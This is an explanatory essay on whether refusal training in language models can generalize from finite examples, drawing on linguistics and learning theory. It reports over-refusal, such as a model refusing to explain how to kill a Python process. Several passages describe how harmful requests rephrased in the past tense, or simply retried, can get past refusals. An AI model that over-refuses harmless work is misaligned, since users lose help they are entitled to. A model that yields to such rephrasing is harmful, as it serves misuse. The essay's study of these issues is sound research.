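# Can refusal training generalize from finite examples? The poverty-of-the-stimulus argument applied to AI safety training

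## What the argument says and the terms it uses

The poverty-of-the-stimulus argument in linguistics is about how children learn to speak. Children hear a limited sample of sentences that fits more than one possible grammar, yet those who grow up with the same language end up with much the same grammar. Linguists who accept the argument infer that children contribute something of their own, because the sentences alone could not determine which grammar they learn. Noam Chomsky named the argument around 1980, and linguists, psychologists and philosophers have disputed it ever since.

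Developers of AI language models face a similar puzzle. They train a model on a finite set of harmful requests to refuse, then release it to people who can phrase requests in unlimited ways. For the model to refuse the right requests among those it never saw, something must enable it to generalize from the examples.

### Safety training, refusal and over-refusal

A language model is a neural network that produces text piece by piece. In pretraining, it learns to predict the next piece of text across a vast body of writing. A pretrained model can continue nearly any text, including dangerous instructions. Safety training then teaches the model which requests to decline and how to behave safely. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) describes a simple version, in which developers pair harmful queries with refusals and train the model further on the pairs. A refusal is a response in which the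 model declines to do what a request asks. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) separates two parts that a refusal can have, a statement that the model will not help and a rationale.

OpenAI long trained its ChatGPT models either to comply fully or to refuse outright, depending on the user's apparent intent. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, call this approach brittle. In their example, OpenAI's o3 model fully answered a neutrally worded request but refused a request for exactly the same information in slightly more suspicious wording. For GPT-5, the company moved to "safe-completions", a training method that scores the model's output instead of the user's intent. The reward is a helpfulness score multiplied by a safety score, so a clearly unsafe answer gets no reward however helpful it is. This changes what the model learns to judge, but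 the training prompts are still a finite sample.

Over-refusal is the opposite mistake, refusing a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one. In the standard example, from *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* (Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues, 2023), a model was asked "How can I kill a Python process?", which is a question about stopping a computer program, and replied that doing so would be neither ethical nor legal. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) cites work that attributes such failures to overgeneralization from words or meanings, and names two test sets of harmless prompts with risky-looking language, XSTest and OR-Bench.

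A model that refused everything would never assist with harm, so evaluators now tend to score over-refusal and harmful compliance together. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) does this with its Safety Index. Current models do well on the usual tests, which cover only the kinds of request that evaluators thought to include. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, Anthropic reports very low over-refusal rates on prompts about its usage policy, user wellbeing and bias. The card for Claude Opus 5 reports an over-refusal rate among the lowest of any recent model, and high rates of harmless responses to harmful single-turn requests.

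### Two arguments that look alike

One worry about learning from examples is that they are finite. Language has no longest sentence, so no training set can contain every harmful request, just as no child hears every English sentence. This alone does not show that a learner who handles new cases must have some special innate ability.

The conclusion does not follow. *Large Language Models and the Argument from the Poverty of the Stimulus* (Lan, Chemla and Katzir, 2024) defends the linguists' argument but not this version of it, because going from finite input to an infinite language is "something that most learning algorithms do" and implies no bias that a linguistically neutral learner would lack. Even a crude spam filter that has learned to block every message containing the word "lottery" can classify an unlimited number of new messages. Safety training can also work with few examples.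 Bianchi and colleagues found that a few hundred safety demonstrations, 3% of the examples in a later round of training, made a LLaMA model substantially safer.

The other worry is underdetermination, and it is the linguists' argument. It concerns which infinite set the learner ends up with. Write $X$ for the set of possible requests, and let a rule $h$ assign "refuse" or "answer" to each of them. A training set $S$ is a list of pairs $(x_i, y_i)$, each a request with its correct treatment, and $h$ fits $S$ if $h(x_i) = y_i$ for every pair. The training set underdetermines the rule when two rules $h$ and $h'$ both fit it and there is a request $x$ outside it for which

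$$h(x) \neq h'(x).$$

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026) give a simple example in *Alignment via Generalization*. A cow detector trained on photographs of cows in grassy fields may come to rely on the grass and then miss a cow standing on sand, because "cow" and "grassy background" fit the photographs equally well.

*The Argument from the Poverty of the Stimulus* (Lasnik and Lidz, 2016) opens with Chomsky's 1955 remark that a speaker who has encountered a limited set of utterances can produce an indefinite number of new ones and distinguish new grammatical utterances from ungrammatical ones. Lasnik and Lidz add that any finite set of utterances fits infinitely many languages, and they regard the argument as essentially the old philosophical problem of induction. In that general sense, finite data always leave the rule underdetermined, because changing any rule's verdict on one unseen request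 produces a rival that fits the data perfectly. But every learner faces rivals of this sort, whatever it is learning. The argument has force when the rivals are natural ones that a sensible learner might well adopt, yet all the learners avoid them.

Pullum and Scholz (2002), in *Empirical assessment of stimulus poverty arguments*, list thirteen separate claims that writers have blurred together under the argument's name, including that children learn fast and that their input is finite, incomplete and contains errors. The version they consider strongest is the narrower claim that people come to know facts about their language even though the sentences that would be crucial evidence for those facts are too rare for a child to count on hearing. Pearl (2021), in *Poverty of the Stimulus Without Tears*, also treats errors in the data as a separate problem. In refusal training, if an annotator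 carelessly pairs a harmful request with a helpful answer, the correct rule no longer fits every training example, which is a different problem from several rules fitting the data equally well.

### Three rules that fit the same refusals

A toy example makes the tie visible. Let stealing cookies stand in for harm. A developer trains a model to refuse "How do I steal cookies from the jar?" and "How do I steal a slice of the birthday cake?", and to answer "How do I bake cookies?" and "How do I ice a birthday cake?" At least three rules fit these examples:

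- the harm rule: refuse harmful requests;
- the tense rule: refuse harmful requests in the present tense;
- the word rule: refuse requests containing certain words (here, "steal").

On new requests they part.

| New request | Harm rule | Tense rule | Word rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| How do I steal pie from the pantry? | refuse | refuse | refuse |
| How did people steal cookies from the jar? | refuse | answer | refuse |
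| How do I sneak cookies out of the jar? | refuse | refuse | answer |
| How did people sneak cookies out of the jar? | refuse | answer | answer |
| How do I steal second base? | answer | answer | refuse |

(One could object that a question in the past tense is a history question and deserves an answer. Sometimes it does. Here the stipulation is that the answer would serve a thief today just as well, so the harm rule covers it.)

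A developer who sets aside some of the original examples for testing gets requests like the pie request, and all three rules pass. The rules give different results only under distribution shift, a difference between the kind of inputs a model sees in training and the kind it receives later. Even then, a single score may not reveal which rule the model has. The usual score is the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests in a fixed test set that a model answers. Four of the five requests in the table are harmful. A model with the tense rule and a model with the word rule each answer two of them, so both score 50%, but they fail on different requests, and only the word rule also over-refuses.

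*Deactivating Refusal Triggers* reports that models learn something close to the word rule in practice. During safety training, they pick up linguistic cues from the harmful queries, including some that are harmless in themselves, and then refuse benign queries that contain those harmless cues.

### The argument in five steps

Yang, Bisazza and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument*, set out the linguists' reasoning as follows.

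1. Goal: a learner has to find the target rule $h_0$ in a set of candidate rules $H = \{h_0, h_1, \ldots, h_n\}$.
2. Constraint: the input is finite, noisy and sometimes misleading, and does not contain enough evidence to eliminate most of the competitors.
3. Observation: learners reliably arrive at $h_0$ all the same.
4. Logical problem: it is not obvious how a general-purpose learning procedure could pick out $h_0$ from that input.
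5. Conclusion: learners must have biases, specific to language, that guide them to $h_0$.

One of their examples is the English question "Who did he trust Jack after seeing?" Children reliably come to treat it as wrong even though nobody tells them it is.

Most of the disagreement is about the move from step 4 to step 5, since "not obvious how" is a weaker claim than "impossible". *Language Models Generalize to Human-like Word Order Preferences* (2026) describes the opposing camp, which holds that general learning mechanisms can extract the rules from regularities in the input. Pearl draws a weaker conclusion that both camps can accept, which is that children have some prior knowledge or ability that makes them generalize as they do. This is usually called inductive bias, meaning whatever makes a learner prefer one rule over others that fit its data equally well. Pearl stresses that "prior"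 does not mean "innate". A child may have acquired the bias from earlier experience, and that earlier learning would then need its own explanation.

The weaker conclusion is the useful one for language models because they have already been through pretraining when safety training starts. Whatever a model learned in pretraining about tense or theft is prior to safety training, but it is not built in. An inductive bias is also not good in itself, since a model that reliably settles on the word rule has one too.

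Step 3 of the argument does not carry over directly to refusal. Linguists observe that children succeed and infer the bias from that success, but it is in doubt whether refusal training succeeds, because researchers have measured safety-trained models that fail on exactly this change of tense. For refusal, the argument therefore supports only a conditional conclusion. If the examples fit the harm rule and the tense rule equally well, and nothing about the model favors the harm rule, then correct refusals in the past tense would be luck. A developer needs to know which bias would make the model favor the harm rule, and whether training can instill that bias.

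The refusal case is easier to study in another respect. Pullum and Scholz, who doubted that linguists had done the empirical work, insisted that anyone using the argument show that the crucial sentences were missing from the learner's experience. This is nearly impossible for a child, because nobody has a complete record of what one child heard, and Lan and colleagues point out that experimenters cannot control it either. A developer can search the safety-training file for past-tense refusals, or remove them and train again, though pretraining text is far harder to check.

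### Kinds of evidence

Linguists sort a learner's evidence in two ways. Positive evidence consists of examples that fit a rule, and negative evidence consists of examples marked as not fitting it. Direct evidence consists of examples of the construction being learned, while indirect evidence consists of examples of related constructions, from which the learner has to infer how that one works.

Suppose the question is whether refusal covers the past tense. A training example in which the model refuses "How did people steal cookies from the jar?" is direct positive evidence, and it eliminates the tense rule. An example in which the model answers "How did people bake cookies?" is direct negative evidence, and it eliminates nothing because all three rules allow an answer. Refusing "How will I steal cookies tomorrow?" is indirect positive evidence. It eliminates the tense rule as stated, but not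 a rule that covers only the present and the future, so the model still has to infer that tense does not matter. Answering "How do I steal second base?" is indirect negative evidence. It eliminates the word rule but has no bearing on the past tense.

Children get very little direct negative evidence. Pearl notes that adults seldom correct them explicitly, and that children seem to ignore the corrections they do get. A developer can give a model as much negative evidence as they like, and has to give some to prevent over-refusal. A fourth possible rule is to refuse harmful requests and also any request containing "steal". It agrees with the harm rule on every harmful request, so no number of correct refusals can rule it out. Pearl calls the same problem in children's learning the "Subset Problem": when the correct rule covers only part of what a rival covers, every positive example fits both.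 Unless the model draws a statistical inference from what never appears in its training examples, only an example of answering a harmless request that contains "steal" can separate the two rules. The tense rule covers too little, so refusals of the harmful requests it misses will rule it out. In both cases, somebody has to think of the rival rule before they can write the example that rules it out.

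Nobody can write an example for every rival, so much depends on compositional generalization, which is the handling of new combinations of parts that each appeared in training. Researchers call the easier form lexical generalization: the model handles a known word in a known structure where it had not met that word. For example, a model that has seen "steal cookies" and "bake muffins" treats "steal muffins" correctly. The harder form, structural generalization, is the handling of a structure that training never contained, such as a request inside a story inside another story. Coverage is the extent to which the training examples include the parts and kinds of combination that later inputs use.

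Developers can also write the intended rule down in a model spec, or constitution, which sets out how a model should behave and why. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls the company's own version a "formal framework for model behavior". The reasons given in a spec could matter a good deal here. Suppose the developer's stated reason for the refusals is that the cookies belong to somebody else. That reason applies to sneaking as much as to stealing, in any tense, and does not apply to baseball.

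## What learning theory says about finite examples

Learning theory is the mathematical study of what a procedure can infer from examples. Defenders of the poverty-of-the-stimulus argument have relied on one of the field's oldest results, E. Mark Gold's 1967 theorem on the limits of what any learner can infer from positive examples alone.

### Gold's theorem

In Gold's setting, a language is a set of sentences. A learner, which can be any procedure, receives sentences from the language one at a time. They may come in any order and with any repeats, as long as every sentence in the language eventually appears. After each sentence, the learner guesses a language. It identifies the language in the limit if, after finitely many guesses, it settles on the right one and never changes its guess again, even if it cannot detect that it has settled.

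Gold proved that no learner can identify every language in a class from positive examples if the class contains every finite language and at least one infinite one.

To prove this, suppose that some learner can identify every finite language, and let the infinite language be $L_\infty = \{s_1, s_2, s_3, \ldots\}$. If we show the learner $s_1$ over and over, it must eventually guess $\{s_1\}$, because this is a legitimate presentation of that language. We then alternate $s_1$ and $s_2$ until it guesses $\{s_1, s_2\}$, then add $s_3$, and so on forever. Every sentence of $L_\infty$ eventually appears, so the whole sequence is a legitimate presentation of $L_\infty$. But the learner changes its guess infinitely many times, so it never identifies $L_\infty$.

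For refusal, the infinite language is the set of all harmful requests, and a finite language is a list, such as "refuse these two requests about cookies and cake, and nothing else". If a model were trained only on refusals, and the possible rules included every such list as well as the general rule, no training method could guarantee that the model would learn the correct rule.

*Gold's Theorem and Cognitive Science* (Johnson, 2004) describes how the theorem entered the debate about how children learn language. According to the argument, children get no negative evidence, so something must keep them from settling on too large a language, most likely an ability that is specific to language and unlearned, and therefore innate. People often take Gold's theorem to be the exact mathematical form of this reasoning.

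The theorem does not support the last step. It shows that a learner given only positive examples cannot treat every language as possible, but it doesn't show where that restriction comes from. The class in the theorem also includes finite lists of sentences, which nobody thinks are possible human languages. In 1980 Dana Angluin worked out which classes a learner can identify from positive examples. Each language in the class needs a "tell-tale", which is a finite set of its sentences. Any smaller language in the class that lies wholly inside the first must lack at least one of those sentences. Once the tell-tale has appeared, the learner can guess the language without risking that the true one is a smaller language inside it. In Gold's class the infinite language has no tell-tale, because any finite set of its sentences is itself a language in the class.

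Another reply is that Gold's proof needs a sequence of sentences built to defeat one particular learner, and children don't hear sentences chosen that way. In 1969 James Horning studied sentences drawn at random from a probabilistic grammar, which gives each of its rules a probability of use. He showed that a Bayesian learner that starts out favoring simpler grammars can then identify the grammar from positive examples, with probability one. When sentences are drawn at random, the absence of a construction is evidence against grammars that predict it. If a grammar predicts that 1% of sentences will contain some construction, the chance of hearing 1,000 sentences without it is about 1 in 23,000.

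Angluin showed in 1988 that this result holds for far broader families of languages, provided the learner knows in advance what sort of probability distribution the sentences come from. Without that knowledge, random sampling gives the learner no advantage over Gold's original setting. Nick Chater and Paul Vitányi argued in 2007 that an ideal learner that favors short descriptions could learn to predict a language from positive examples alone, although no computer could run that learner.

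### What labels change

Gold also considered learners who eventually see every possible sentence, each labeled as in the language or not. These labels remove the obstacle. The learner can list the candidate languages and always guess the first one that fits all the labels so far. Any wrong language disagrees with the right one on some sentence, so the learner rules it out once that sentence appears.

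Safety training supplies both kinds of label because it includes requests the model refuses and requests it answers. Even when developers add only a few hundred refusals, as Bianchi and colleagues did, they mix them with many more ordinary requests that the model answers. Gold's theorem therefore does not apply directly to refusal training, and citing it as proof that such training must fail is a misreading.

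His positive result for labeled examples offers little reassurance, though, because it assumes that every possible request, including every past-tense one, eventually appears with its correct label, and it sets no limit on how long that takes.

### How many examples are enough

In 1984 Leslie Valiant proposed a learning goal, now called probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, for which theorists can work out how many examples a developer needs to collect. The goal allows the learner to end up with a slightly wrong rule and, with small probability, to fail altogether. *Formal Learning Theory Kernel* contrasts the proofs in the two traditions. Gold's proofs construct, for each learner, a sequence on which it fails, while Valiant's rely on the tendency of random samples to resemble their source.

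Let $H$ be a finite set of candidate rules that includes the correct one. Draw $m$ requests independently from some distribution, label them correctly, and let the learner pick any rule in $H$ that fits them all. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the chosen rule will be wrong on at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of new requests from the same distribution, provided that

$$m \geq \frac{1}{\varepsilon}\left(\ln|H| + \ln\frac{1}{\delta}\right).$$

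We call a rule bad if it is wrong on more than a fraction $\varepsilon$ of requests. A bad rule gets one random request right with probability below $1-\varepsilon$, so it fits all $m$ training requests with probability below $(1-\varepsilon)^m$, which is at most $e^{-\varepsilon m}$. There are at most $|H|$ bad rules, so the chance that at least one fits the whole training set is at most $|H|e^{-\varepsilon m}$. Requiring this to be no more than $\delta$ and solving for $m$ gives the bound.

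Take every rule that someone could write down in 1,000 bits, which is about 125 characters of plain text. There are at most $2^{1000}$ of them, a number with 302 digits, but its natural logarithm is only about 693. With $\varepsilon = \delta = 0.01$ the bound is

$$m \geq 100 \times (693.1 + 4.6) \approx 69{,}800,$$

or about 70,000 examples. The number of possible requests appears nowhere in the formula, so the figure is the same whether there are a million of them or infinitely many. Confidence is cheap: cutting the chance of failure from one in a hundred to one in a million takes only about 920 more examples. The length of the rule costs more, and rules of 2,000 bits need about 139,000.

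Labeling mistakes greatly increase the number of examples needed, because the learner may have to settle for a rule that fits most of the examples instead of all. The standard bound requires $m \geq \frac{1}{2\varepsilon^2}\ln\frac{2|H|}{\delta}$ examples for every rule's error on the training set to lie within one percentage point of its true error, which is about 3.5 million examples for the same set of rules.

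The theory therefore gives a sufficient number of examples, but the calculation assumes that the rule is short. A language model with 8 billion parameters stored at 16 bits each has $2^{128{,}000{,}000{,}000}$ possible settings, for which the bound is roughly 9 trillion examples, far more than any safety-training set contains. A version of the same proof also holds if the learner prefers shorter rules without a hard limit on length, with the length of the rule it picks replacing the 1,000 bits. In both cases, the small number of examples depends on an inductive bias that the examples did not supply.

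### What the bound leaves out

The guarantee covers new requests from the same distribution as the training examples, and it limits only the average error on them. A rule can mishandle every harmful request in the past tense and still meet the guarantee, as long as those requests make up less than 1% of the total.

The tense rule (refuse harmful requests in the present tense) can survive training if harmful requests in the past tense are rare. Suppose they make up one request in 100,000. A set of 70,000 examples then has about an even chance of containing none, in which case the tense rule fits every example. Its error is 0.001%, a thousandth of what the bound permits. If the distribution contains no such requests, the rule's error is zero, so it counts as fully correct by the theorem's measure.

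More data from the same source would help in the first case but not in the second, where a developer could collect a billion present-tense requests and still have no evidence about past-tense ones.

A low average error rate also offers little protection against someone who chooses the inputs. A user who discovers that the model answers harmful requests phrased in the past tense can send only those, and the model's error rate for that user is 100%. Even a user who doesn't know which requests will work can find one by trying repeatedly. If a model answers 1% of harmful requests and the attempts are independent, a hundred attempts will produce at least one answer with probability $1 - 0.99^{100}$, or about 63%.

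(Developers could in principle draw the training examples from the requests that attackers send. The bound would then cover attackers, but only until they changed their methods.)

### No free lunch

Now suppose the learner has no preference for short rules or any other kind. If there are $N$ possible requests, $H$ contains every way of assigning "refuse" or "answer" to them, so $|H| = 2^N$. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the bound requires more than $69N$ examples, which is many times the number of possible requests.

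For any unseen request, each rule that fits the training set can be paired with another that differs only on that request, so exactly half of these rules refuse it and half answer it. A learner that treats all these rules as equally likely can do no better than a coin flip on any unseen request, no matter how many examples it was trained on.

Under the no-free-lunch theorem, which David Wolpert proved in general form in the 1990s, every learner does equally well on unseen cases when its performance is averaged over all possible rules. A method that extends refusal from present-tense requests to past-tense ones does well if the developer wanted the model to refuse harmful requests in any tense, but badly if the developer wanted refusals only in the present tense. The training examples are the same in both cases, so they cannot explain why the method succeeds in the first.

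The theorem does not show that refusal training is hopeless, because developers do not pick their intended rule at random from all $2^N$ assignments, most of which nobody could write down. They want rules that people can state and understand. A model that favors such rules has an advantage, but it may still favor a different one from the rule the developers intended.

### The size principle

Bayesian accounts of learning make the learner's preferences explicit by giving each rule $h$ a prior probability $P(h)$. After seeing examples $D$, the learner multiplies each prior by the likelihood $P(D \mid h)$, the probability of getting those examples if $h$ were the true rule, and rescales the results to add up to one.

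Suppose that a teacher picks $n$ examples at random from the cases a rule covers. If there are $|h|$ such cases, all equally likely, then each example has probability $1/|h|$, and

$$P(D \mid h) = |h|^{-n}$$

as long as every example falls under the rule. If even one falls outside it, the likelihood is zero. (For infinite sets, a rule's share of the total takes the place of a count.) Psychologists call the consequence the size principle. Among the rules that fit, smaller ones gain on larger ones with every example.

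*Review of Shaun Nichols's Rational Rules* (May, 2023) illustrates the principle with dice. A friend chooses one die from a collection with between six and ten sides and rolls it twelve times, and every roll comes up below six. Any of the dice could produce those rolls, but the six-sided die is about 460 times as likely to do so as the ten-sided die.

The same arithmetic can also favor a narrower refusal rule. If present-tense requests are half of all harmful ones, each present-tense example is twice as probable under the tense rule as under the harm rule. After ten such examples, the evidence favors the tense rule by $2^{10}$, or 1,024 to 1. A learner that initially considered the harm rule a thousand times more likely would now be undecided, and ten more examples would lead it to favor the tense rule by about a thousand to one. Adding refusal examples can therefore narrow the rule a model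 learns if the examples all share a feature the developer did not intend.

One refusal of a past-tense request reverses this completely. The tense rule gives such an example zero probability, so it drops out no matter how far ahead it was. (Annotators make mistakes, so a cautious learner might wait for a second or third example.)

The formula assumes what psychologists call strong sampling, in which someone draws the examples from the cases the rule covers. If a developer sets out to illustrate refusal and writes ten requests, all in the present tense, the lack of variety looks like evidence that the rule covers only present-tense requests. Under weak sampling, someone draws requests without regard to the rule and labels them afterwards. If ten requests from a log of user traffic are all in the present tense, that reflects how the users write. The pattern is equally likely whether the rule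 covers only the present tense or every tense, so the choice between the two rules depends only on the prior.

Ordinary safety training resembles weak sampling in one respect, even when developers handpicked the requests. In its usual supervised form, training adjusts the model to predict the response to each request, but not to predict which requests appear. Two rules that prescribe the same responses to every training request therefore get the same score, and the size principle favors neither the tense rule nor the harm rule. How the model responds to past-tense requests then depends on the biases from its architecture and pretraining, and on how the training procedure moves through the possible rules.

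People do appear to take account of sampling, though less than psychologists first thought. In a 2007 experiment, Fei Xu and Joshua Tenenbaum showed learners three objects with the same made-up name. Some learners had a knowledgeable teacher pick the objects, and others picked for themselves. Learners with a teacher gave the word a narrower meaning, even though the objects were of the same kind in both conditions. Lewis and Frank (2016), in *Understanding the Effect of Social Context on Learning*, repeated the experiment five times. The original found an effect of 1.49 standard deviations among 14 adults. Their first replication, with 195 adults, found an effect of 0.17, too small to distinguish from chance. The five replications pooled together showed an effect in the same direction, but a much smaller one. Fernbach (2006), in *Sampling Assumptions and the Size Principle in Property Induction*,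 found that people follow the size principle more often, though still not consistently, when they know that the sampling is strong.

### How people learn the scope of a prohibition

Children face a version of the refusal problem when they learn what they are not allowed to do. Adults object to particular acts, and the child has to work out how far each rule extends. John Mikhail, a legal scholar and philosopher, has argued that the evidence children get is too poor for them to do this, so people must be born with a moral grammar.

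Mikhail's best-known evidence comes from trolley cases. Most people judge that a bystander may divert a runaway trolley onto a side track, where it will kill one person instead of five. Most also judge that the bystander may not push a large person off a footbridge to stop the trolley, although the numbers are the same. Lopez (2018), in *Learning Moral Rules*, explains that these judgments fit the doctrine of double effect, under which harm done as a means to a good end is worse than equal harm that is only a side effect. Judging this way requires people to track ends, means, side effects and wrongs such as battery. Mikhail finds it implausible that they learned this from instruction. Studies of conversations at home give his view some support, since parents seldom explain moral rules to young children and mostly say things like "no!" and "don't!"

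*Rational Learners and Moral Rules* (Nichols, Kumar and colleagues, 2016) instead offers the size principle, which requires no innate grammar. The things a person does are a subset of what they do or allow to happen, and intended harms are a subset of foreseen harms. If every violation a child hears about is something that somebody did, the narrow rule ("don't do this") fits better than the broad one ("see to it that this doesn't happen"). Lopez, a coauthor, adds the everyday example that a child may get a sharper scolding for taking another child's cookie than for failing to share.

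In their experiments, people saw examples of violations and then judged new cases. *Learning social rules* (2016), a commentary on the paper, reports that when every example described someone causing a bad outcome, people extended the rule to other acts and other outcomes, but not to someone who failed to prevent a bad outcome. They counted such failures as violations only if the examples had included some.

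Ayars and Nichols (2017), in *Moral empiricism and the bias for act-based rules*, report that a single example of a violation was enough for people to infer that a rule covered only acts. The size principle explains little of this inference. If acts were half of all the cases under the broad rule, one example would only double the odds in favor of the narrow rule, so the inference must depend mostly on the prior. Ayars and Nichols suggest that people acquire this prior by learning many rules, most of which concern acts, and forming an "overhypothesis", a general expectation about what rules are like. An innate bias would produce the same behavior in this experiment.

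The most detailed numbers come from Partington, Nichols and Kushnir (2023), in *Rational learners and parochial norms*. They told 480 adults about an island with roughly 100 inhabitants in two invented groups, the Hibbles and the Glerks. About a third of each group wore a ribbon. Participants then watched a video in which four ribbon-wearers, all from the same group, were each declared "against the rule". They had to decide whether a ribbon-wearer from the other group was also breaking the rule. The conditions differed only in the population share of the group shown in the video, which was 20%, 50%, 80% or 100%. The researchers also ran the 20% and 80% conditions with 120 children aged five to eight.

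If two candidate rules have equal priors and the first group makes up a share $\beta$ of the island, the size principle gives the broad rule a probability of $\beta^4/(1+\beta^4)$ after four violations. The table compares this probability with how often people applied the rule beyond the group they had seen.

| First group's share of the island | Size principle, equal priors | Adults | Children |
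|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | under 1% | 28% | 52% |
| 50% | 6% | 39% | not tested |
| 80% | 29% | 48% | 55% |
| 100% | 50% | 70% | not tested |

As predicted, adults more often interpreted the rule narrowly when all four violations came from a small minority, which would have been a striking coincidence if the rule applied to everyone. Seven- and eight-year-olds did the same, but five- and six-year-olds mostly applied the rule to everyone in both conditions.

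Every group also generalized far more than the formula predicts, which Partington and colleagues attribute to a prior in favor of inclusive rules. Something like that must be at work, because the size principle never favors the broader of two rules that both fit the examples. On its own, it favors a rule that covers only the examples, which would mean no generalization at all, as Xu and Tenenbaum (2007) pointed out in *Word learning as Bayesian inference*.

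But a fixed prior does not fit the numbers well. If the adults' 28% in the first row reflects their average degree of belief, they must have started by favoring the broad rule by about 240 to 1, while the 48% in the third row implies only about 2 to 1. People seem to notice sample size and group size but give them much less weight than the formula does, which agrees with the weak sampling effects Lewis and Frank found.

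In related experiments reported in *Unspoken Rules* (2018), people who learned a set of prohibitions tended to assume that everything else was allowed, and people who learned a set of permissions assumed that everything else was forbidden. Those who learned one rule of each kind still tended to assume that unmentioned actions were allowed. They did so less when the action could cause harm, so what they already knew about harm affected their judgment. A model that was similarly cautious about harm would have some protection against harmful requests that its training left out.

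None of this refutes Mikhail. The participants already had concepts such as rule, group, intention and cause, and the researchers supplied the short list of candidate rules. A nativist can reply that these are what need explaining, and that showing statistical learning could produce a moral distinction does not show that it does so in children. The rules in the experiments are also much simpler than the doctrine of double effect or the law of negligence. May argues that many familiar wrongs are omissions or side effects, such as unpaid debts and forgotten birthdays, and that a theory of moral learning has to explain the broad rules covering these as fully as it explains narrow ones. May also suggests that if AI systems fail to learn moral rules under the conditions in which children learn them, that may count against Nichols's account.

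The experiments show that adults can draw fairly consistent boundaries from one to four examples, and that these boundaries depend heavily on their prior expectations. Participants applied a rule about ribbons to another group more readily than the statistics warranted, but did not extend a rule about causing harm to failures to prevent it. *Learning social rules* also raises the possibility that a learner who considers a rule's purpose will notice a loophole, as laws sometimes have, and extend the rule to close it. The size principle cannot account for this because it considers only which cases a rule covers, not why it covers them.

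## English questions, learned by children and by neural networks

The best-known example in the debate about how children learn grammar is the English yes/no question. To turn "The dog in the corner is hungry" into a question, a speaker moves the auxiliary "is" to the front and says "Is the dog in the corner hungry?" Auxiliaries are helping verbs such as "is", "can", "will" and "has". A child who hears questions like this one could conclude either that speakers move the first auxiliary in the sentence or that they move the auxiliary of the main clause. Both rules give the same question here because the sentence has only one auxiliary.

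The two rules give different results when the subject contains an auxiliary, as in Chomsky's example "The dog that is in the corner is hungry". Moving the main auxiliary gives "Is the dog that is in the corner hungry?" Moving the first one gives "Is the dog that in the corner is hungry?", which English speakers reject. Linguists call the main-auxiliary rule hierarchical because a speaker has to group the words into phrases to apply it. The first-auxiliary rule is linear because it depends only on word order.

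The linear rule arguably takes less mental work, which makes it a natural rival. Legate and Yang (2002), in *Empirical re-assessment of stimulus poverty arguments*, point out that simple questions also fit other rules, such as "move the last auxiliary" and "move the auxiliary whose position in the sentence is a prime number". Pullum and Scholz credit the linguist Robert Freidin with noticing that the correct question about the dog also fits a rule that lets speakers move any auxiliary. This is another case of the Subset Problem, because the question shows that the main auxiliary can move but not that the first one can't.

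### What children say and what they hear

Crain and Nakayama (1987), in *Structure Dependence in Grammar Formation*, got thirty children aged three to five to ask such questions, using prompts like "Ask Jabba if the boy who is watching Mickey Mouse is happy." Yang and colleagues put the children's accuracy at 38% up to about age four and a half, and 80% after that. But according to Legate and Yang, the children never made the mistake that the first-auxiliary rule predicts. The evidence for a hierarchical bias therefore comes from the kind of error they avoided, not from their accuracy alone.

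Pullum and Scholz describe an experiment on second-language learners that had less clear results. The participants were eleven Japanese teenagers who had learned simple English questions but not yet relative clauses (phrases like "that is in the corner"). Japanese forms questions by adding a particle, so they could not copy the English pattern from their first language. One of the eleven made the supposedly impossible error, and three avoided the construction. A nativist could reply that people learn a second language differently from a first.

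The next dispute was over what children hear. Chomsky had claimed that a person might go through much or all of life without meeting a question that separates the two rules. Pullum and Scholz found five among the first 500 examples they checked in the *Wall Street Journal*, including "Is what I'm doing in the shareholders' best interest?" The *Journal* isn't typical of what children hear, but they also found three in a single recording of adults talking to a girl called Nina, including "Where's the other dolly that was in here?" They estimated that such questions make up between 0.1% and 1% of what children hear.

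Legate and Yang replied that showing the evidence exists does not show that there is enough of it. To estimate how much is enough, they looked at other two-way choices that children settle at about the same age. English-speaking children stop leaving out subjects at around three. The evidence that English requires subjects comes from sentences such as "There is a cat", in which "there" only fills the subject position. These made up 1.2% of adult sentences (140 of 11,214). Dutch and German children master a word-order rule at about three, and the evidence for it is similarly frequent. French children master a rule about verb placement at eighteen months, and the evidence for it makes up about 7% of sentences.

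The crucial questions were far rarer. All the recordings of Nina contained 46,499 adult sentences, of which 14 were crucial "wh" questions (questions with a word such as "where" or "what") and none were crucial yes/no questions. Crucial questions therefore made up 0.03% of the sentences, a fortieth of the yardstick. (Legate and Yang give 0.068%, which is the share among questions only.) Recordings of a boy called Adam contained four crucial questions in 20,372 sentences.

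This is good evidence that the crucial questions are relatively rare, but they may not be rare in absolute terms. Lan and colleagues use an estimate that children hear 11 million words a year. At seven words to a sentence, a child of three years and two months has heard about five million sentences, and 0.03% of those is roughly 1,500 crucial questions. Whether 1,500 examples are enough depends on the learner. Using the frequency of these questions as a yardstick also assumes that children learn the rule from them. If children work out how phrases behave from other sentences, that frequency may be a poor predictor of when they will master the rule.

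### What leads a network to the hierarchical rule

Yang and colleagues review two decades of attempts to find out which rule a neural network learns. In 2005, simple statistical models based on short word sequences seemed to pick the correct questions. In 2008, other researchers found that this success did not extend to other types of question.

R. Thomas McCoy, Robert Frank and Tal Linzen then trained networks to convert statements into questions, using examples that fit both rules, and tested them on sentences for which the rules give different questions. Networks that processed sentences as trees, with words grouped into phrases nested inside larger phrases, generalized hierarchically better than ordinary networks did. Later studies found that transformers, the type of network behind current language models, also failed on this task, as did networks trained on real speech to children.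 At that point it looked as though a network needed tree structure built in to learn the hierarchical rule.

Several other changes also helped. Kabir Ahuja and colleagues trained networks to predict each next word instead of converting one sentence into another, and these networks did better. *How linguistics learned to stop worrying and love the language models* (Futrell and Mahowald, 2026) describes a related experiment by the same group on verb agreement. The training text contained sentences like "I saw the key to the cabinets", but none in which other words separated a subject from its verb. The networks still favored "The key to the cabinets is on the table" over the version with "are", even though the noun next to the verb is the plural "cabinets". They had extended a hierarchical rule to a structure absent from their training.

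Other groups got improvements by training for much longer, using data with more deeply nested sentences, and giving the network information about what sentences mean. Most of these results come from artificial languages or simplified English, so they are better evidence of what can produce a hierarchical bias than of what produces it in children. They also show that the bias doesn't have to come from the architecture, because two networks of the same design can learn different rules from the same sentences if one trains longer or has a different objective.

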